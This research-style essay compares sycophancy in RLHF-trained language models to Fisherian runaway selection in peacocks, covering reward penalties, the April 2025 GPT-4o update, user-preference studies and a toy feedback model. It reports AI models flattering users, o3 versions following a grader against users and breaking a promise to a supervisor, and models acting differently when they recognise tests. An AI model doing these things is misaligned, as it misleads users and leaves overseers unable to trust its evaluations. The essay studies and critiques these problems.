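So the same reward model made one form of sycophancy rarer under best-of-N and more common under reinforcement learning. The starting models and the prompts differed, and the experiments don't show which difference mattered. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that sycophancy is like a single ornament that grows steadily with optimization pressure. Praising a weak argument and repeating a mistake about a poet are separate behaviours, and a reward model may favour one and penalize the other. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favoured agreement on some prompts and correction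 on others.

Even where sycophancy fell, the reward model restrained it only weakly. Sharma and colleagues made a less sycophantic version of the model by adding an explicit request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling with this version consistently produced less sycophantic answers than sampling with the original.

In another test, the researchers told a model to agree with users' misconceptions, then had a judge choose the best of 4,096 answers. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer about 75 per cent of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth did so about 25 per cent of the time. Selection can only favour traits that are present, and in those cases the model had presumably produced no truthful answer.

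### Penalties and competing rewards

The KL penalty is the part of the training objective most like natural selection against a long tail. In the earlier example, where a pressure of 1 raised the rate of endorsement to 54 per cent, the penalty stopped the rise there because further endorsement would have added more to the penalty than to the reward. A similar balance stops the exaggeration of the tail in Lande's model.

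The KL penalty grows with distance from the base policy, whether the change is harmful or helpful. Raising the rate of endorsement from 30 to 54 per cent gives a KL divergence of 0.12, and so does cutting it from 30 to 10 per cent. In Lande's model, survival also falls as tail length moves away from θ in either direction, but θ is the best tail length for survival, whereas the base policy is only where training started. If the base policy is already sycophantic, the penalty makes the sycophancy harder to correct.

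Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance from the base policy. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They add that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Other rewards can restrain sycophancy more selectively. Suppose one reward gives corrections a point more than endorsements, and another does the reverse. If the developer weights them 0.7 and 0.3, corrections lead by 0.4 points. At an optimization pressure of 5, the rate of endorsement then falls from 30 to about 5 per cent. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, endorsements lead by 0.2 points and the rate instead rises to 54 per cent. Changing only the weights can therefore reverse the direction of training.

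Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement itself. On prompts where the user's belief is false, it subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward for any answer that endorses the belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic on a given prompt:

λ = max{0, (1/k) × ln(m₁/m₀)}

As before, k is the optimization pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of endorsements and corrections. When every endorsement earns one point more than every correction, the required penalty is one point, which cancels the bonus.

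When rewards are uneven, stronger training pressure can require a larger penalty. In the earlier example with a few unusually charming endorsements, no penalty is needed at a pressure of 0.1, but about 1.76 points are needed at a pressure of 1, even though endorsements still earn less than corrections on average. A developer who increased the pressure without raising the penalty could lose the protection.

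Because this penalty applies to the ornament directly, it resembles reduced survival more closely than the KL penalty does. It still only returns the model to the base policy's level of sycophancy, so if the base policy endorses false claims 30 per cent of the time, the trained model would too. Training also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Shapira and colleagues note that agreement is often implicit, and that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The detector must also target only agreement with false beliefs, since a model that avoided agreeing with users who were right would be no more accurate.

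Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Researchers have yet to test whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

Penalizing one exaggerated trait may also fail to fix the wider problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

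### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably strengthened the shift. OpenAI had earlier said that it focused too much on short-term feedback, in an explanation that a user reposted on the company's forum as *Sycophancy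 in GPT-4o* (2025).

This is much like the example with two competing rewards. The new training gave more weight to users' existing taste for flattery, so that taste did not need to grow stronger. OpenAI called this an early assessment, though, and the account gives no measurements of how much each change contributed.

Pre-release tests did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

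The trial with users was a particularly poor safeguard against this fault. If people tend to like agreeable answers, asking them whether they like the new model applies the same preference a second time. Peahens' preferences would likewise be a poor test of whether peacocks' tails had grown too long, because those preferences favored longer tails in the first place.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch.

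A developer can withdraw a flattering model within days, much as a breeder can stop using a line of birds. Wild peacocks have no equivalent check. But the developer has to notice the fault first, and OpenAI released a flattering model to the public before it recognized how serious the problem was.

### Has sycophancy kept growing?

In its 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more prone to "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. This comparison suggests that something restrains sycophancy, because otherwise each new model should be more sycophantic than the last.

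This looks like selection against the ornament, with a small overshoot in the other direction. But the evidence covers only two models from one developer, and capable models can behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did.

The problem also affects Anthropic's stronger models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43 per cent of transcripts contained evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A low sycophancy score from such tests may therefore overstate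 the improvement users will see.

Independent research suggests that sycophancy remained common across the industry. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models from several companies, partly on about 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly. The researchers chose posts where most commenters had blamed the writer, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

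That result shows how sycophantic the models were, but not whether they were becoming more so. To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask successive models the same questions, preferably in a form the models did not recognize as a test. The evidence here supports neither steady growth nor a general decline in sycophancy.

Further training may also change whose approval a model pursues. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They examined how far each version would follow its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, when what the grader rewarded conflicted with what users or developers wanted.

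A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike when the users and the grader prefer the same thing. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one test, the documents for one copy described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. If both copies wrote code in the style their documents said the grader preferred, they were following the grader rather than the users.

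Later versions generally sided more with the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty with a task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

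The models were following a grader and sometimes acting against the user, so this is not sycophancy in the usual sense. But a model that follows a grader might stop flattering people only where it expects a penalty. A developer who relied on tests to decide when to withdraw a model could then miss the problem.

Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Højmark and colleagues' results show a model acting on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and doing so more strongly after further training, but they do not show that o3 was capable of such deliberate manipulation.

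## Whether the choosers change too

Training against a frozen reward model is not a runaway process, because the preference that drives selection stays fixed. But developers replace their reward models, AI systems now judge other AI systems, and users' tastes may change as they get used to chatbots. Any of these could strengthen the choosers' preference for agreement as models become more agreeable, which is the feedback a runaway needs. The evidence so far shows that many people like flattery, but it does not show that exposure to flattery strengthens this preference.

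### Two different covariances

The theorem of Shapira and colleagues and Lande's model depend on different covariances. The theorem's covariance, between agreement and reward, measures selection on the model being trained. Its counterpart in Lande's equations is Gβ, the response of the ornament to selection.

Fisher's process needs a positive genetic covariance, B, between tail length and preference, meaning that males with long-tailed sons also tend to have choosier daughters. A language model's answers vary in how much they agree with the user, but they don't carry a preference that could be passed on. Training can therefore make the model more sycophantic for a thousand steps without changing the bonus that the reward gives for agreement.

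### Is there any positive feedback?

A commenter on *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* argued that Fisher's process has no positive feedback, giving an example in which a tail of size 0 is best for survival and every hen prefers a tail of size 0.5.

Lande's model partly supports the commenter's expectation of a compromise. If α is 0.2 and there is no genetic link between tail and preference, males that start at 0 settle at 0.5/1.2, or 0.42. If there is a link, with B/G at 0.25, the average preference rises a quarter as fast as the average tail length. Males then settle at 0.53 and the hens' average preference at 0.63. Tails end up longer than the 0.5 that hens originally preferred, even though no hen gained anything by preferring longer ones.

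The genetic link creates positive feedback, but the feedback is too weak for a runaway because each hen in the commenter's example has an absolute favourite. If the hens' preferences were open-ended, the same link would be enough. The commenter was therefore right to expect stability in this example, but wrong to assume that a preference changes only when the change benefits the hen.

### A toy model of the feedback

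A toy model, invented here for illustration, applies the same logic to rounds of training. Let x be the rise in the log-odds of a sycophantic answer since the start, and y the choosers' preference for agreement. Penalties and competing rewards push back with a strength of c for each unit of x, so the net force towards sycophancy is

s = y − cx

Each round, x rises by s and y rises by ks, where k measures how much the choosers' taste grows as flattery spreads (earlier formulas used k for optimization pressure). The next round's force is (y + ks) − c(x + s), which equals s(1 + k − c). The force therefore grows if k is larger than c and shrinks if k is smaller. In Lande's condition, B/G corresponds to k, and α + ε corresponds to c.

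Suppose the model starts with a 30 per cent sycophancy rate, so that x = 0, and let y = 0.5 and c = 0.2.

| Feedback (k) | Force multiplied each round by | Rate after 5 rounds | Rate after 10 rounds | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 70% | 80% | Settles near 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 77% | 92% | Settles near 98% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Force keeps growing |

In the middle row, the choosers' preference doubles from 0.5 to 1, and the process still settles down. A growing taste for flattery therefore leads to a runaway only if it grows faster than the resistance does.

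The rate of sycophancy is also a poor way to detect a runaway, because it can't go above 100 per cent. A stable process that settles at 98 per cent looks almost the same as a runaway that has reached the limit. The intensity of flattery has no such limit, since a model that already praises every poem can start calling each one a masterpiece. Researchers would need to measure how extravagant the praise becomes or, better still, how the choosers' taste changes.

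### Reward models retrained on new answers

Developers often run RLHF in rounds. In each round, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model and optimize the policy again. So the reward model changes in response to the policy, which looks like the feedback that Fisher's process needs.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human raters and labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round. Overoptimization generally shrank from round to round as the new reward models matched the simulated raters more closely. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting the policy from the same model each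 time gave the best results.

The simulated raters never changed their preferences, so the experiment shows what retraining does when preferences are fixed, but not whether human raters' preferences would change. If the first reward model underestimates how much the raters like flattery, later ones may reward it more, but only until they match the raters' preferences, so the increase can't become a runaway.

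As the policy becomes more sycophantic, new comparisons may also provide less evidence about how raters choose between agreement and truth. If 30 per cent of answers endorse the user's mistake and the rest correct it, 42 per cent of random pairs contain one of each. If 98 per cent endorse it, only 4 per cent of pairs do. The latest answers alone would then provide little evidence about corrections for training a reward model, so there is good reason to keep the older comparisons.

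Repeated rounds of training can still increase sycophancy when the preference is fixed. In some of their runs, Wolf and colleagues started each round from the policy left by earlier rounds and measured the KL penalty from there. In the toy model, this resets the penalty for flattery to zero at the start of each round. If every round ran until it settled, a constant preference of 0.5 would raise the rate of flattery from 30 to 84 per cent in the first round and to 98 per cent in the second. These increases are equal in log-odds, whereas in a runaway they would get larger.

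### AI judges related to the policy

AI judges that share weights with the policy come closest to the joint inheritance in Fisher's process. In self-rewarding training, one model writes answers, scores them and then trains on its own scores. The next version inherits the model's tendencies in both writing and scoring, much as a chick can inherit genes for a long tail and for preferring long tails.

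The link is weaker when the judge and the policy are separate models but one was trained on the other's output. Such a judge may favour the policy's answers, a problem known as preference leakage. But this could be a fixed bias towards a familiar style, and k exceeds zero only if the judge's preference for agreement grows as the policy becomes more agreeable.

Researchers could measure this fairly directly by training copies of one model to different levels of sycophancy and then asking every copy to judge the same pairs of answers. If the more sycophantic copies also gave agreement more credit, the slope of that relationship would be an estimate of k, much as comparing sons' tails with daughters' preferences gives an estimate of B/G. With the toy model's numbers, the process would be stable at a slope of 0.1 but not at 0.3.

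Shapira and colleagues suggest that explicit rules or supervision by models could avoid the biases of human raters. That seems right for a judge with independent standards, such as a program that checks proofs. A judge derived from a sycophantic assistant might reintroduce the same bias. A developer who suspects this can freeze the judge, which returns k to zero, or replace it with an unrelated one.

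### Chatbot text in training data

Web text collected since about late 2023 contains a lot of ChatGPT output. A base model trained on this text may behave like a sycophantic assistant when prompted to act as a chatbot, even though it has had no RLHF. This makes newer models harder to study. If RLHF adds little sycophancy to such a model, that may be because the model had already learned it from the output of an earlier model that RLHF had made sycophantic.

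Training on chatbot text, by itself, passes on sycophancy (the ornament in the analogy) but not raters' preference for it. In the toy model, if chatbot text raised the starting rate of sycophancy from 30 to 50 per cent, the same fixed preference would raise it to 92 per cent instead of 84. Sycophancy could therefore build up over several generations of models while raters' tastes stayed the same.

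The preference for agreement could be passed on too, because developers often build reward models from pretrained language models. If pretraining text made the reward model favour agreement as well, the same data would shape both the chooser (the reward model) and the displayer (the language model it scores). But the reward model is then trained on human comparisons, which should pull it back towards the raters' preferences. The feedback loop would be strongest where human comparisons are scarce, or where an AI judge works without them.

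### Users whose tastes shift

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that people's preferences can change through their interactions with AI, and that alignment research is wrong to treat them as stable and formed in advance, as it usually does. It adds that much of the research on how people respond to computers uses single sessions, which can't show such a change.

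The best-known study of users' taste for flattery has this limitation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of the Stanford study later published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. After eight rounds, the people with the sycophantic chatbot judged themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship.

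Cheng and colleagues found that people rated a flattering chatbot's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts, gave similar results. These are good reasons to expect user ratings to reward flattery. But each person used only one chatbot, once, so the results don't show that the preference for flattery grows over time.

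Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, also found a standing preference for sycophancy. They had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

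In a separate three-week experiment with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned most participants to one of the three chatbots. People felt increasingly understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, and the feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one. Other ratings, such as mood after a conversation, stayed flat or fell. The sycophantic group also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice, but this difference appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a stable preference than a growing one.

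Participants in the three-week study did not get to choose between chatbots. Letting them choose before and after the three weeks would be a good test of whether exposure to flattery increases people's preference for it.

Any such test needs a comparison group, because people may warm to any chatbot they use repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people through five days of conversations about relationships. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, more than personalization did.

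Preferences can shift in other ways. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with OpenAI, followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. People could choose both. The shift towards AI occurred among people assigned to personal or open-ended conversations, but not among those assigned to impersonal topics.

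People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards. This is a correlation, and people who were already drawn to AI may have invited more validation. The study also compares AI with humans, so it can't show whether people came to prefer a flattering AI to a candid one.

The most detailed evidence on exposure concerns relationship-seeking, a trait related to sycophancy. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how much relationship-seeking behaviour a model showed, such as humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the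 twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

Yet people became sadder about ending their conversations over the weeks, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also left people about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split in which liking fades while wanting grows, and they warn of "self-reinforcing cycles of demand".

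If flattery works the same way, the sign of k depends on what developers measure. Ratings of each conversation mostly measure liking, so the reward for flattery would weaken with exposure, making k negative. With k = −0.1, the toy model settles at 69 per cent, below the 84 per cent it reaches with a fixed preference. Return visits are closer to a measure of wanting, and training on them could make k positive.

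The same trial gives another reason to doubt a runaway. Appeal peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the most intense version put people off. Their preferences resemble those of a hen that favours a particular tail length more than those of a hen that always favours a longer one.

The average preference for flattery among a chatbot's users could also rise without anyone changing their mind. People who enjoy flattery may move to the most flattering chatbot, while people who dislike it leave. If the developer then trains the next version on the remaining users' ratings, flattering models will tend to be paired with raters who like flattery. This is conjecture, but it resembles the pairing of choosy hens with long-tailed cocks that creates Fisher's covariance.

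### Who pays for a bad preference

If a hen's preference leaves her with fewer chicks, the preference tends to become rarer. Suppose this effect removes 5 per cent of the preference each round in the toy model. With k = 0.1, sycophancy now peaks at about 82 per cent after eleven rounds and then drifts back towards 30 per cent, instead of settling at 98. With k = 0.5 it still runs away. Mead and Arnold note that in some models where the preference reduces the number of offspring, the ornament and the preference can grow and shrink in an endless cycle.

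RLHF mostly lacks this check. A paid rater typically earns the same for choosing the flattering answer as for choosing the accurate one. A reward model's task is to predict raters' choices, so if raters favour flattery, a model that favours it too is doing that task. In this respect, RLHF is close to Lande's assumption that a chooser loses nothing by choosing, so if k exceeded c, little would stop the preference from growing.

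Flattery does harm users. After three weeks, people given the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people given the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But users who are harmed keep rating answers, and the harm can change their ratings only if they notice it and blame the chatbot. That seems unlikely when the same people found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful. Some of the harm also falls on people who never rate the answer, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology.

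Sycophancy can also harm developers, as it did when OpenAI had to withdraw its GPT-4o update. But Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy while it keeps users coming back.
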